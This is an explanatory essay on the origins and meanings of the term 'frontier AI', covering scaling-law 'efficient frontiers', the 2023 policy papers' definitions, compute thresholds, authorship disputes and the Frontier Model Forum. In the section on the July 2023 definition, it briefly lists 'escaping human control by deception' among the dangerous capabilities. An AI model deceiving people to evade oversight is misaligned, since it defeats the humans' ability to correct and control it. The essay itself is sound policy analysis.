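# The "frontier AI" label: its industry origins and the criticism of its connotations

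## What "frontier" meant before 2023, and the first uses of "frontier AI"

"Frontier AI" means the most capable artificial intelligence models of a given time. *What Are Frontier AI Models*, written for American lawmakers by the Washington think tank Third Way, describes them as "the most advanced AI models ever created", able to reason through complex problems, write software and power agents that use digital tools on their own. The phrase became the usual term in AI policy during 2023, but it is a few years older, and the word "frontier" already had several meanings when AI researchers adopted it.

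People now use the label in two senses. In the *leading-edge sense*, a model is "frontier" if it is among the most capable at the time. In the *danger sense*, a model is "frontier" if it could have capabilities that severely threaten public safety, whatever its rank. The most capable model might be harmless, and a dangerous model remains dangerous after a rival overtakes it, so a model can be "frontier" in one sense but not the other. The danger sense comes from policy papers of mid-2023, and the earlier uses of "frontier AI" have little to do with it.

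Today's frontier models are *foundation models*, which developers train on broad data and people can then adapt to many tasks. A *frontier developer* is a company or other body that trains frontier models. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, and regulators use it as a rough measure of how capable a model will be. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave a simple way to estimate it. A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and has $N$ *parameters*, the values that training adjusts. To process one token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or $2N$ operations. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about $4N$ more, so training takes about $6N$ operations per token, or $6ND$ for $D$ tokens.

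A law that regulates "frontier models" has to define the term so that someone can decide whether a given model is covered. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a 2024 paper, describes what would happen without a clear definition. Some companies would do more than the law requires out of caution, while others would unintentionally do too little and face penalties. The public would get weaker protection and more litigation. Policymakers have also chosen different names for roughly the same thing. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used "dual-use foundation models", and the European Union's AI Act uses "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Neither is a synonym for "frontier models", though all three terms are meant to single out the most advanced systems.

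Usage is even looser outside legislation. According to *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a review of the field's vocabulary, people often use "foundation model", "generative AI" and "frontier AI" interchangeably, even though the choice of term can affect what reaches the policy agenda and whether a law is enforceable.

### Older meanings of the word

In its most familiar, territorial sense, a frontier is a border between two countries or, in American usage, the moving edge of settlement. The American usage owes much to an 1893 essay by the historian Frederick Jackson Turner. Enthusiasts of the early internet applied the image to computing. John Perry Barlow wrote that this frontier, unlike earlier ones, had no end, and he and his co-founders named their civil liberties group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, as Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders recall in Schneier on Security's *How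 the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI*.

Scientists and engineers also use "frontier" for the forefront of their own work. In *Frontier AI* (2023), a post on the history of the phrase for the blog Making Science Public, Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science, quotes the Oxford English Dictionary's definition of the adjective: "At the forefront or cutting edge of research or technology; pioneering, innovative." The dictionary's first example, from a 1955 issue of the American periodical *Ordnance*, says that "guided missiles are indeed at the frontier of our technology". Its other example is a tweet from August 2018 that lists artificial intelligence, blockchain and biometrics among "frontier technologies" that can help with problems of development and health. Missiles are dangerous, but Nerlich remarked that the 1955 sentence stressed innovation.

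Ten years before the missile example, Vannevar Bush (1945) used the territorial image in *Science: The Endless Frontier* to argue for public research money. Bush ran the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development, which oversaw American military science, and wanted a permanent federal agency to fund research in peacetime. His report reproduces a November 1944 letter to him from President Franklin Roosevelt, which includes the line "New frontiers of the mind are before us". (Bush had drafted the letter himself, according to Roger Pielke Jr. in *A “Sedative” for Science Policy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology.) In his covering letter, Bush wrote that the "pioneer spirit" was still vigorous and that science offered it "a largely unexplored hinterland".

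Bush argued that the American government had always helped to open frontiers, as when it opened the seas to clipper ships and gave land to pioneers. Those frontiers had more or less gone, but the frontier of science remained, so the government should open that one too. Pielke thinks this was brilliant rhetoric because it drew on an image that Americans already loved and gave Bush a ready answer to opponents of the spending.

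Bush thought that most research in industry and government applied existing knowledge, while colleges, universities and a few research institutes spent most of their effort on "expanding the frontiers of knowledge". In his view, the speed of advance depended on how many trained scientists the country had. He treated the frontier as a public project and companies mainly as users of what others found there.

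Economists use the word more exactly, to mean the outer boundary of what is achievable. The standard classroom case is the *production possibilities frontier*, a curve that shows the most an economy can make of two goods with the resources and technology it has. In OpenStax's *The Production Possibilities Frontier and Social Choices*, an economy on the curve can get more of one good only by giving up some of the other. A point inside the curve is wasteful, since the economy could have more of both, and a point outside is out of reach. Better technology or more resources push the whole curve outward. In an example from a Macmillan economics textbook, an economy that makes only aircraft at first produces 25 Dreamliners and 20 small jets. An output of 30 Dreamliners and 25 small jets lies outside its original frontier but becomes possible once the economy has grown enough.

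AI researchers borrowed this boundary for their work on *scaling laws*, formulas that relate a language model's size, data and training compute to its *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text. A developer with a fixed compute budget $C$ faces a trade-off much like the economy's. Because $C \approx 6ND$, a bigger model has to make do with fewer tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at Google's DeepMind laboratory to find the best split. In one of their three approaches they fitted the loss with the formula

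$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $E$ is the loss that even an ideal model would have, the second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on too little text. To find the best model for a budget, put $D = C/6N$ into the formula and look for the $N$ at which the loss stops falling. That happens when $\alpha A/N^{\alpha} = \beta B/D^{\beta}$, so that a slightly larger model would lose as much from missing data as it gains from extra parameters. Solving for $N$ gives a best size that grows as $C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$. Repeat this for every budget and the answers trace a line, which the DeepMind team called the "efficient frontier". Read the other way round, the line marks the cheapest way to reach each level of loss.

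Two DeepMind models illustrate the idea. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The rough formula $6ND$ gives about $5 \times 10^{23}$ operations for Gopher and $6 \times 10^{23}$ for Chinchilla, and Hoffmann and colleagues treat the two budgets as the same. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%. Gopher was inside the curve, like the wasteful economy, because the same compute could have produced a better model.

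This frontier has a point for every compute budget, including very small ones. The DeepMind team estimated that a model with 400 million parameters and 8 billion training tokens also lies on it, at about one thirty-thousandth of Gopher's compute. Such a model would not count as a frontier model in today's sense. Gopher could fairly be called one, since it was among the largest language models of its day, but it was well off the frontier DeepMind estimated.

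The curve is also an estimate that has been revised. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. The DeepMind results put both figures at a little over three. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the earlier error to extrapolating from the early part of training runs, before the models had converged. It also cautions that Chinchilla's rule of thumb, roughly 20 tokens per parameter, is best only for someone who wants the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. Developers now often train small models on far more text than that because small models are cheap to run afterwards, so many good commercial models are deliberately off the efficient frontier.

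### "Frontier AI" in 2018 and 2019

The phrase "frontier AI" turns up later than any of these meanings. Nerlich looked for it in October 2023, after an exchange on social media about whether OpenAI had coined it. The Oxford English Dictionary had no entry. She then searched Nexis, a database of news articles, for "frontier AI" and "frontier artificial intelligence", and skimmed the results from 2006 onwards. Despite the quotation marks, the search returned hundreds of irrelevant hits, because journalists often write about AI as the next, new, last or final frontier. Genuine uses of the phrase began around 2018. Quite a few came from Chinese news outlets and were neutral in tone.

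The earliest case she quotes is from *China Daily* of 12 March 2018, which reported the science minister, Wan Gang, as saying that China would train experts "to tackle key and frontier AI-related science issues". This is rather weak evidence for a fixed phrase, because "key" and "frontier" both seem to describe the issues rather than AI. Her next example has the same problem. In April 2018 *CIO Magazine* wrote that China was leading the way on "frontier AI research such as deep learning", where "frontier" most naturally describes the research.

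Nerlich also searched Scopus, a database of academic publications. "Frontier AI" returned nine results, the first of them a 2019 article by Chinese authors about AI in medicine and healthcare. They worried about the ethical challenges of "frontier AI research and development" and wanted a global framework to govern it. "Frontier artificial intelligence" returned three articles. The first, also by Chinese researchers and from 2019, was about finance. It clearly used "frontier" loosely, since its examples of frontier technologies included expert systems, which are programs that apply hand-written rules and were an old idea by then.

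Translation may explain why so many of the sources are Chinese, though Nerlich did not explore this. The Chinese word *qianyan* means a front line or leading edge, and it is commonly translated as "frontier". If the sources were translating *qianyan*, several of the earliest cases simply use the adjective in its dictionary sense and are weak evidence of how the policy term began.

Her method has limits, some of which she pointed out. She skimmed the results and did not count them. Next to the Chinese finding she wrote "More research needed!", and she moved from 2019 straight to 2023, "leaving out a lot of developments". All her search terms were English. Nexis mainly covers news and Scopus mainly covers journals and conference papers, so both could easily miss blog posts, company announcements and preprints, where AI researchers publish a great deal. The search shows that the two words appeared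 together in print by 2018, without any suggestion of catastrophe, but it can't establish who first used them as the name of a class of models.

Her post does not mention Turck (2018), an essay titled *Frontier AI* and dated 15 April 2018. In it, Matt Turck, a venture capitalist, asked how far away artificial general intelligence (AI that can think like a human) was. Most of his writing on AI had been about how to build start-ups, but here he went "a bit upstream" to see what the research laboratories were doing.

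He reported that in 2012 the winners of ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, had trained their network in five or six days on two graphics chips, and that by 2017 a Japanese team could train a network on ImageNet in 15 minutes with 1,024 chips. He also described generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates fake images and another is trained to detect them; AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself to play chess at master level in four hours; and research that models how infants learn. In answer to the question in the title, he wrote that the pace was dizzying but that the researchers themselves kept stressing how far there was to go.

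The phrase "frontier AI" does not appear in the body of the essay, and Turck never defines it. The title does not fit any single kind of system, since the essay covers everything that looked new in AI research that spring, and it does not discuss large language models. Turck describes dangers of AI in general, including fake video, job losses and Elon Musk's worry that a machine might harm people simply because they were in its way, but he does not use "frontier" to single out the systems that cause them.

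One of Turck's observations does anticipate the later usage. He saw fundamental research moving into the laboratories of Google, Facebook, Microsoft and the other large internet companies, which had the data and the computing power. They also paid millions for the best researchers, whom universities were struggling to keep. Bush had placed the frontier of knowledge in the universities, but by Turck's account a good part of it, at least in AI, had already moved to a handful of firms.

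Schneier and Sanders also give 2018 as the date, and they write that people were using "frontier AI" as early as that year for the powerful foundation models behind applications like chatbots. The phrase was in use by then, but neither Turck's essay nor any of Nerlich's examples from 2018 and 2019 applies it to such models.

### What the laboratories wrote before May 2023

The frontier that AI laboratories defined in these years was a mathematical one. Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, devoted an appendix of their January 2020 paper to the "compute-efficient frontier". They defined it with two equations, one giving the loss for any model size and compute budget, and the other giving the model size with the lowest loss for that budget. From these they worked out that a developer on the frontier should stop training while the loss is still about 10% above the level it would finally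 reach. They speculated that, with networks that grow as they train, a developer might stay on the frontier "for an entire training run". For them, being on the frontier depended on how efficiently a developer used compute, not on how much it used.

Three years later, Anthropic used the word differently in *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023. A section on "frontier models" explains why a company worried about AI should build powerful AI itself. Anthropic wrote that it existed largely because it was necessary to do safety research on "frontier" AI systems. It put the word in quotation marks but did not define it in the text or the footnotes. The next sentence refers to "large models", and the rest of the section uses the two expressions interchangeably. A reader would take "frontier" to mean roughly the largest and most capable models of the moment, which is the leading-edge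 sense.

Neither text connects the policy term to the scaling-law graphs, although several of Anthropic's founders had worked on those laws. "Frontier" had been an ordinary adjective for advanced technology since at least 1955, so Anthropic could have picked it up elsewhere.

In the March 2023 text, Anthropic argued for a connection between the frontier and danger rather than making danger part of the meaning of "frontier". It suggested that the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level. It said that some safety techniques worked only on large models, and that researchers needed to see how such techniques changed as models grew. It also expected that, if future large models did turn out to be very dangerous, only work with large models could produce convincing evidence of it. A critic could accept the label and still reject all of these arguments. Anthropic also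 wrote that it did not think the systems then available, which included the frontier models of March 2023, posed "an imminent concern".

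## How policy papers with laboratory co-authors defined the term in 2023

In March 2023, Anthropic wrote of "demonstrations of frontier capabilities" and of systems "far behind the frontier" without saying where the frontier was. A policy paper gave a definition on 25 May.

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues argued that developers should test their models for abilities that could contribute to a disaster, such as skill at cyberattacks or weapons design. By "extreme" they meant harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They expected such risks to appear first in a group of models they called the frontier.

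Ten of the paper's 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, including the first author, Toby Shevlane. Two more worked at OpenAI and one, Jack Clark, at Anthropic, so frontier developers employed 13 of the 21. The other eight came from universities and from research groups such as the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

One 2023 paper "loosely" defined a frontier model by two conditions. The model has to be close to, or above, the average capabilities of the most capable existing models, and it has to differ from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. According to a footnote, working out "average capabilities" would take many judgement calls about which tests to include and how to weight them. The first condition is there because a more capable model can do more things, including harmful ones, and the second because researchers understand novel models less well. An exact copy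 of the leading model would meet the first condition but not the second. This makes sense if the aim is to find surprises, because testers who have examined the original already know what the copy can do.

Danger is not part of this definition. Shevlane and colleagues predicted that extreme risks would be "especially concentrated" on the frontier in the near term, but that prediction could turn out false without changing the meaning of "frontier". Their diagram also separates the two, showing the frontier as a boundary that leading developers push outward, with the dangerous models at points further out. They had a separate rule of thumb for deciding whether a model was dangerous, which did not depend on the model's rank. Under that rule, a model should be treated as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it pursued harmful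 aims of its own.

Shevlane and colleagues already used much of the later policy vocabulary, including "frontier models", "frontier labs" and "frontier AI developers". They told these developers that they had a "special responsibility" to support testing, because they had resources that others lacked and were the most likely to release something dangerous by accident. The announcement on DeepMind's website, *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane, 2023), likewise referred to responsible developers "operating at the frontier of AI capabilities". In all these phrases "frontier" means the leading edge of AI, and most of the people who wrote them worked for leading AI companies.

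### The July definition, clause by clause

Six weeks later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) added danger to the definition, describing a frontier AI model as a highly capable foundation model that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". The paper's introduction adds "global security", and its appendix sets a stricter test by requiring "good reason to believe" that the model could have these capabilities. Seven of the paper's contributors, including first author Markus Anderljung of GovAI, had also worked on the earlier paper.

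Anderljung and colleagues gave "highly capable" the least explanation, with no benchmark or score. In a footnote, they described frontier systems as having general-purpose functionality and "relatively advanced and novel" capabilities, which amounts to a less strict wording of the May paper's two conditions.

"Foundation models" has its usual meaning, so a system that only recommends videos or only composes music does not qualify. The appendix tries to define "broad" training data more precisely as data that covers many economically or strategically useful tasks, which includes a large crawl of web text but not a set of weather records. Anderljung and colleagues thought this was still too vague for a regulation and suggested that a regulator might instead list particular kinds of model, or particular behaviours such as answering questions competently on many topics.

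This clause excludes narrow models, even very dangerous ones. In one case, researchers had used a drug-discovery system to search for the most toxic molecules it could find. It generated more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be at least as deadly. Anderljung and colleagues cited this case as a sign that dangerous capabilities "are starting to emerge", but a page later they excluded such systems from their definition.

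Their reason concerns the developer's intent. Someone who trains a model to maximise toxicity intends the danger, or at least foresees it. They argued that existing laws should already cover that person, whose state of mind makes liability easier to establish. The developer of a general model may not have intended any danger and may not know what the model can do. A footnote adds that a foundation model still counts if someone could *fine-tune* it (train it further on specialised data) into a severe danger in one narrow field.

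This is a decent argument for regulating the two kinds of model separately. It also shows that the July definition requires a "frontier" model to be general as well as dangerous to the public. The maker of a general model might not foresee the danger.

Anderljung and colleagues avoided the term "general-purpose AI" because the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, and other legislation already used it. They also wanted a term for a narrower class of systems, since many general-purpose systems are neither advanced nor new.

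The most important words in the definition are "could possess", because many of the paper's safeguards apply before anyone knows what a model can do. For example, a developer would assess the risks before training begins and again before deciding whether to release the model. If the definition covered only models that *do* have dangerous capabilities, developers could not tell in time whether these safeguards applied.

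They also doubted that developers could predict those capabilities. A model's overall loss falls smoothly as compute grows, as scaling laws describe, but particular skills can appear abruptly. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Anderljung gave the example of multiplying two three-digit numbers, which language models do very badly until a larger one suddenly manages it. Users discover other abilities only after release. They found that GPT-3's answers improved when they asked it to reason step by step, and one user discovered, years after the model came out, that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction.

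Some researchers think the sudden jumps appear because tests give credit only for exactly right answers, and that progress would look smooth if near misses also earned credit. Anderljung and colleagues replied that exactly right answers are often what matters, and that nobody knows beforehand which of the smoother measures will predict them.

The word "could" sets no lower limit, since almost any large model could have a skill that nobody has noticed. To draw a usable line, Anderljung and colleagues suggested, as one approach, focusing on models that advance the state of the art. An initial way to identify these was by a very large amount of training compute, perhaps more than any developer had used so far. They advised regulators to assume that the next generation of leading models could be dangerous enough to qualify. The July paper therefore defines "frontier" by danger and uses a model's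 place at the leading edge as the main evidence of that danger.

In conversation, the definition could leave out danger. When 80,000 Hours asked why the paper dealt with frontier models in particular, Anderljung described them as "very broadly capable" and often "pushing the frontier of capabilities", then cited the risks as a reason for studying them.

*"Severe risks"* means significant physical harm, or the disruption of key functions of society on a global scale, whether by misuse or by accident. The paper gives four examples of capabilities that might be enough:

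- letting a non-expert design and make a biological or chemical weapon
- producing highly persuasive disinformation, tailored to each individual, with very little instruction from the user
- carrying out cyberattacks of unprecedented power
- escaping human control by deception

Anderljung and colleagues said it was not clear where the line for "sufficiently dangerous" should fall. Disinformation is the most awkward example on their list, because they also noted that existing generative models might already be useful for disinformation campaigns. A reader who thought the chatbots of 2023 were already persuasive enough to cross that line would have had to call them frontier models for that reason alone.

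### Why the definition was not ready for law

The paper raised the possibility of licensing frontier developers, so it mattered which models counted as frontier AI. But Anderljung and colleagues wrote that their definition lacked "sufficient precision to be used for regulatory purposes", and that it was not their role to settle exactly which models the rules should cover.

The closing section on uncertainties describes the main difficulty with the July definition. A regulator has to know whether a model falls under the rules before applying them, but the definition requires first estimating how likely the model is to be dangerous, and a proper estimate is one of the things the rules were supposed to produce. Some of the co-authors therefore preferred to call development "frontier" if it aimed at "novel and broad AI capabilities", which could be tested by checking whether a model uses more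 training compute than any system already deployed. This definition uses the leading-edge sense of the term and needs no judgement about danger. The paper does not give the names or the number of the co-authors who favoured it.

Appendix A discusses options for a legal definition. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to be able to tell before training whether the rules would apply to a model, so the definition would have to rest on the model's ingredients (data, algorithms and compute) rather than its test performance. They also wanted it to cover only models that there was good reason to suspect of having dangerous capabilities. These aims conflict because, as they acknowledged, nobody had a rigorous method for predicting such capabilities from the ingredients.

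"Frontier AI Regulation" gave a compute threshold as its simplest option, with $10^{26}$ operations as the example. That is about 200 times the compute DeepMind used for Gopher, and the paper estimated that reaching it would require spending about $100 million or more on computing alone. Such a threshold is objective, developers can plan around it, and only those who can afford to comply will cross it. But algorithms improve, so a model trained with the same compute will be more capable a few years later. The paper suggested lowering the threshold over time by a formula, much as American law adjusts some sums of money for inflation. It also noted a loophole in which one developer publishes a model just below the threshold and someone else trains it further until it passes.

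The two senses of "frontier" require the compute threshold to move in opposite directions. It has to rise to keep identifying the leading edge, because the leaders keep using more compute, but it has to fall to keep identifying dangerous models as algorithms improve. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for some dangerous ability, a threshold set at $10^{26}$ to catch that ability should drop to $5 \times 10^{25}$. The alternative definition in the paper's closing section would produce a rising threshold, and the appendix describes a falling one. A law with a single fixed number would soon be out of date under either approach.

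Another option is for the regulator to take the most capable models shown to lack dangerous capabilities and exempt every model that should perform worse than they do. The regulated group then shrinks as more models pass their tests. The weakness is that this comparison could be wrong. Model A may have used more compute and data than model B and turned out to be safe, but B may have a more efficient algorithm and be able to do something that A can't. To rule this out, the regulator would need details that are commercially sensitive and hard to interpret. Any difference between two models might matter, and in a footnote Anderljung and colleagues compared this problem with the May paper's condition that a frontier model be different from others.

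This leaves open which capabilities are dangerous enough to qualify. An expert regulator could keep and revise a list, though the list might grow until it overburdened developers. A legislature could limit the regulator by naming factors to weigh, such as the scale and probability of the harm, but according to the paper, such estimates would likely be "exceedingly difficult and contentious".

They concluded that any definition would probably cover too much, and recommended compensating with clear exemptions, such as one for every model trained with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. A foundation model below that line would then be outside the rules however dangerous it was, so training compute would largely determine which models the rules covered.

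### Four models that separate the two senses

*Regulating the AI Frontier*, which Helen Toner and Timothy Fist wrote after a series of workshops in the summer of 2023, distinguished two senses of the term. One covers models "at or beyond the current cutting edge", and the other covers any model above a certain level of risk. The two groups can differ widely. Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board. Fist, of the Center for a New American Security, had co-written the July paper.

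| Model | Leading-edge sense | Danger sense | July 2023 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in mid-2023 | Yes | Apparently not | Unclear |
| A later general model that can help a novice make a pathogen, two years behind the leaders | No | Yes | Yes |
| A narrow model that designs toxic molecules | No | Yes | No |
| A chatbot that answers school biology questions | No | No | No |

GPT-4, the model that most people in 2023 would have named first, has an uncertain place under the best-known definition of frontier AI. GovAI's *Webinar*, an event about the July paper, listed it with PaLM 2 and Claude as an example of a cutting-edge model. But Anderljung and colleagues wrote that no broadly capable model so far appeared to have sufficiently dangerous capabilities, and that in some cases testers had looked for them. They also recommended applying some of their standards to "current AI systems,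 not just frontier AI systems", which implies that the current ones were not frontier. Yet they also remarked that people can seldom run frontier models on consumer hardware, which suggests that such models already existed.

Conversely, a model can be dangerous without being state of the art. If a leading model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus, and a smaller company matches it two years later, the smaller company's model is as dangerous as the first one was, even though the leaders have moved on. The July paper includes several examples of developers catching up. Stanford researchers tried to recreate ChatGPT about three months after its release by fine-tuning a model from Meta, for less than $600. Another group reproduced DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold 2 after about two years. Anderljung and colleagues expected that regulators would eventually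 be able to identify training runs likely to produce known dangers, even when the resulting model would not be state of the art.

Toner and Fist objected that defining the term by danger would then include models "far behind the state of the art", which is not how people ordinarily use the word. They are right about ordinary usage, but including those models is correct for public safety. A regulator should not exempt the pathogen model because better ones exist, since the reason to regulate it is the danger it poses.

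A model can also leave the danger category without any change in its rank or abilities. Anderljung and colleagues noted that the category depends partly on how well society can defend itself. If every company that makes DNA to order screened its orders for pathogens, a model that helped people design pathogens might no longer threaten the public severely enough to qualify.

The toxicity model could be the best at its task and still not be on the frontier, in the sense of the leading edge, because it can do nothing else. Toner and Fist raised a similar worry about AlphaFold. They thought an advanced version of such a model could pose serious risks, and left open how the law should treat it.

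The school chatbot comes from a table in the July paper that sorts models by assessed risk. The examples range from a chatbot that can answer elementary-school and some high-school biology questions to an assistant that can design a new pathogen and order its manufacture, enough to cause a pandemic on the scale of COVID. The chatbot may well run on a foundation model, so it could meet that part of the definition, but it is not capable or dangerous enough to meet the rest.

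Toner and Fist preferred the leading-edge sense as a basis for regulation because they worried mainly about how little anyone knew about where the newest general models were heading. They allowed for a "thicker" frontier that included models a little behind the very best. Schuett, another co-author of the July paper, made a similar choice in 2024. His *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". He cited both of the 2023 papers for "similar definitions", although his definition, unlike the July paper's, does not mention danger.

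In *Frontier AI Regulation*, an article for the website Lawfare, Anderljung and Korinek (2024) combined the two senses. They define frontier models as those that are "at the frontier in terms of their capabilities" and could also have dangerous capabilities. Because a model must meet both conditions, this definition excludes the pathogen model two years behind the leaders, which the original definition covered. Between July 2023 and October 2024, people who had co-written the same paper used "frontier" for the most capable models, for potentially dangerous ones, and for those that were both.

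### Who wrote the July paper

Eight of the 24 authors listed a laboratory or a technology company among their affiliations. Jade Leung, Cullen O'Keefe, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield listed OpenAI, though Hadfield, a professor at the University of Toronto, named it last of four institutions. Joslyn Barnhart and Lewis Ho were at Google DeepMind, Eric Horvitz at Microsoft, and Sara Hooker at Cohere For AI, the research arm of the developer Cohere. A ninth author, Yonadav Shavit of Harvard, worked on the paper as an independent contractor for OpenAI. The rest came from universities, think tanks, research groups and a law firm.

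A third of the authors is a smaller share than in the May paper, but only three people, Anderljung, Leung and O'Keefe, are marked as having made a significant contribution that included writing, research and setting the paper's direction, and two of them worked at OpenAI. Three more, Barnhart, Anton Korinek and Jess Whittlestone, are marked for editing, detailed input and setting the direction. The other 18 are listed alphabetically and may have done no more than give detailed feedback or take part in a workshop on a draft.

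A disclaimer on the title page adds that, given the size of the group, being an author does not mean endorsing every claim, and that no author's organisation endorses the paper. Critics therefore can't quote the paper as the policy of OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and defenders can't treat each outside co-author as independent support for the definition, particularly when some of the group preferred a different one.

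In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a summary of the paper for GovAI, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager wrote that employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had taken part, and that this naturally raised concerns about bias towards the companies' interests. They called this suspicion "healthy" and asked readers to take little for granted.

### Did OpenAI coin the term?

At the end of September 2023, Infosecurity Magazine claimed in *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI" "in a July 6 white paper" and that the founders of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, adopted it later. In October, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit, Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and society at University College London, also wrote on social media that OpenAI had coined the term, as part of a complaint about who had set the summit's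 agenda. He may have read the claim in the Infosecurity article, which quotes him on another point.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches the risks of AI, asked Stilgoe for a source. According to Making Science Public, Ó hÉigeartaigh said the first proper definition he could find was in the July paper, "with a few OpenAI coauthors, but predominantly others", and that he understood the term to be older. This exchange prompted Nerlich's search.

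The dispute conflates three acts: coining a term (using it first), defining it (fixing its meaning) and popularising it (getting other people to use it).

The phrase "frontier AI" was in print by 2018, so OpenAI did not coin it in July 2023. Anthropic was writing about frontier systems in March 2023, and the May paper refers often to frontier models and frontier developers. Nobody has shown who used the phrase first, and several people may have coined it independently.

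Ó hÉigeartaigh was closer to the truth about the definition, but the May paper complicates his answer too. In it, Shevlane and colleagues had defined the frontier, if only "loosely", six weeks before the July paper. Anderljung and colleagues knew this, because a footnote in their appendix quotes the passage and calls it a definition of "frontier AI". If any one company deserves credit for the first definition of 2023, Google DeepMind has a better claim than OpenAI, because ten of the May paper's 21 authors worked there, including the first author. The July paper added danger to the term's meaning. OpenAI's staff had a larger part in that than "a few" suggests, since two of the three main writers worked there. GovAI named O'Keefe, along with Anderljung, as a lead author.

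Two other things may have encouraged the belief that the term was OpenAI's. OpenAI put the paper by Anderljung and colleagues on its website under its own name, with the heading "Publication" and the date 6 July 2023. Readers who found it there had to check the list of affiliations to learn that most of the co-authors worked elsewhere. The writers also encouraged the idea that the term was new. The abstract refers to "what we term 'frontier AI' models", and six months later Anderljung and Korinek wrote that they and their co-authors had "introduced the term" for capable and potentially dangerous models. This is fair only in the sense that they gave an existing phrase a new meaning.

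The term became popular through organisations that reach more people than a white paper does. On 26 July 2023, twenty days after the paper came out, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft used the word "frontier" in the name of their new industry body, and by September the British government had used it in the name of a taskforce.

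## How the Frontier Model Forum named and defined itself

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, on 26 July 2023. In a joint text that all four published (Anthropic, 2023), they gave it four aims: to advance safety research, identify good practice, share knowledge with governments and academics, and support work on problems such as climate change and early cancer detection. They did not explain why they chose the word "frontier" for the name.

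Reporters disagreed about what kind of body the Forum was. Confino's 2023 Fortune article, *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, called it a trade organisation and perhaps the first true AI lobby. Futurism's *Extracurricular Clubhouse* called it "mostly symbolic" because no government could enforce its rules with fines or prosecutions.

The Forum's legal form fits Confino's description. It is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the American tax code, which covers business leagues and chambers of commerce. Such bodies may lobby, but the Forum states that it does not. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a congressional subcommittee as the Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026) promised not to lobby for specific measures. But he also advised policymakers to build on existing channels for sharing information instead of creating new ones, and asked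 for clear guidance on how antitrust and export control law applies to such sharing. The Forum's list of its output, *Publications*, includes five formal comments to American government bodies. So even if the Forum does not campaign for or against particular bills, it does try to influence how officials regulate its members' models.

Members' fees pay for the Forum. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If its six members paid equal shares, each paid about $500,000 in 2025, which is very little for companies of this size.

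### Who decides whether a company qualifies

The founders set three conditions for joining. A member had to develop and deploy frontier models "as defined by the Forum", show a strong commitment to their safety, and be willing to contribute to joint projects. The founders published these conditions before the Forum had a charter, a board or a director, so there was no board to assess the four companies, which were members from the first day.

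The Forum now has an operating board of members' representatives. The annual report lists six people, one from each company, and four of them work mainly on policy or public affairs. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, applicants "must provide evidence" that they qualify. The page gives an email address for enquiries and names no outside judge, so presumably the board or the staff it oversees makes the decision.

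The founders also planned an advisory board drawn from a range of backgrounds. In September 2024 the Frontier Model Forum still said that this board, a group of leaders from academia, civil society and elsewhere, "will" inform its work. The current description of its governance mentions only the director and the operating board. Advisers could not have overruled the members on admissions, but they would have been the closest thing to an outside check.

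The Frontier Model Forum relaxed its capability requirement for members. At the launch, a member had to develop *and* deploy frontier models. When Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, the Forum said they had been required to show they were "actively building toward or deploying" such models. By 2025, members needed "the expertise and resources to develop or deploy at scale frontier AI models". Read literally, this would admit a company that had never released a frontier model but could, or a cloud company that only ran other companies' models.

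The safety condition for members became more detailed. A member now has to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks to public safety and to society, and publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It also has to have a review process that could delay or suspend a release, and support research by outsiders. Unlike the July paper's definition, the Forum's definitions of a frontier model do not require danger, but a company with the best model could not join if its public position was that the model was harmless.

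### The launch definition and its replacement

In the announcement, the founders defined frontier models as large machine-learning models that could do many kinds of task and would "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". The term was unfamiliar enough that Futurum Group's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Anthropic Form AI Industry Group* treated "foundational models or generative AI models" as synonyms, which loses the distinction the founders were trying to draw.

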